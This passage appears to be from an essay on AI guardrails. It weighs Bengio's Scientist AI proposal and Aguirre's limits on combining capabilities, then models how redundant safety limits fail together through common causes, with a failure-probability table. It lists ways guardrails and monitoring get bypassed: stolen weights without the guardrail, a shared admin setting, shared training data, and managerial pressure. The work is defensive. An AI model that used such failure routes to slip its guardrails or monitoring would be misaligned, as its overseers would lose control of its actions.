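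Bengio and colleagues propose a cheaper guardrail for the short term, an existing language model fine-tuned to explain and estimate risks. A company could build one now. But the argument that the guardrail has no goals would not apply to this model, and the model might have learned the same mistakes as the agent.

### Whether two limits fail together

Aguirre's rule in effect relies on redundancy. It allows two of his three properties with "major efforts to manage" them but rules out all three together. In Keep the Future Human, he compares a tool to a chainsaw and a full AGI to a pet tiger, since a chainsaw can hurt people but isn't inherently unsafe in the way a tiger is. He would also let people combine components into a general and highly capable whole, as long as no component comes close to AGI and people keep strict control.

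Scientist AI and a laboratory robot would be a combination of this kind. Scientist AI is general and the robot acts, so together they have all three properties. Whether the pair behaves like a general agent depends on what passes from one to the other. If the Predictor can only block the robot's actions, the robot can do no more than before, though the Predictor can still control what the robot does by rejecting every option but one. If software turns the Predictor's estimates into new instructions for the robot, the robot carries out plans based on knowledge of every field.

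How much a second limit adds depends on whether the two fail for different reasons. If each fails independently in 1% of cases, both fail in one case in 10,000. Engineers often allow for shared causes by assuming that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures also disables the other. If each safeguard fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly βp + ((1 − β)p)².

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both fail if each fails in 1% of cases | Both fail if each fails in 0.1% of cases |
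|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 900 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 2,000 |

Making each limit ten times as reliable makes a double failure 100 times rarer if the two limits fail independently, but only about ten times rarer if even a tenth of their failures share a cause. Past a certain point, a developer would do better to remove shared causes than to improve either limit.

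Some of those causes are easy to predict. A thief who gets into the company's servers can copy the agent without its guardrail. One mistake by an administrator can open the network and turn off the monitoring if the same settings control both. Narrow permission and a guardrail are especially likely to fail together, because both are usually software around the model. Narrow competence works better with a guardrail, because switching off a drug-design model's guardrail doesn't teach the model to hack.

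The plan to have one Scientist AI train specialists and then guard them creates a less obvious common cause of failure. If its data wrongly suggests that a family of compounds is harmless, the specialist will learn to propose those compounds and the guardrail will approve them. Using different Predictors for training and guarding would help only if they also learned from different data, but both would draw on the same scientific literature.

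A developer can measure part of this risk by giving the agent and the guardrail the same 100,000 difficult cases. If each gets 1% wrong and their errors are independent, both should fail on about ten of the same cases, so 200 joint failures would reveal a shared weakness. The test would miss causes outside the software, such as a manager who is behind schedule on a launch and orders staff to remove both limits.
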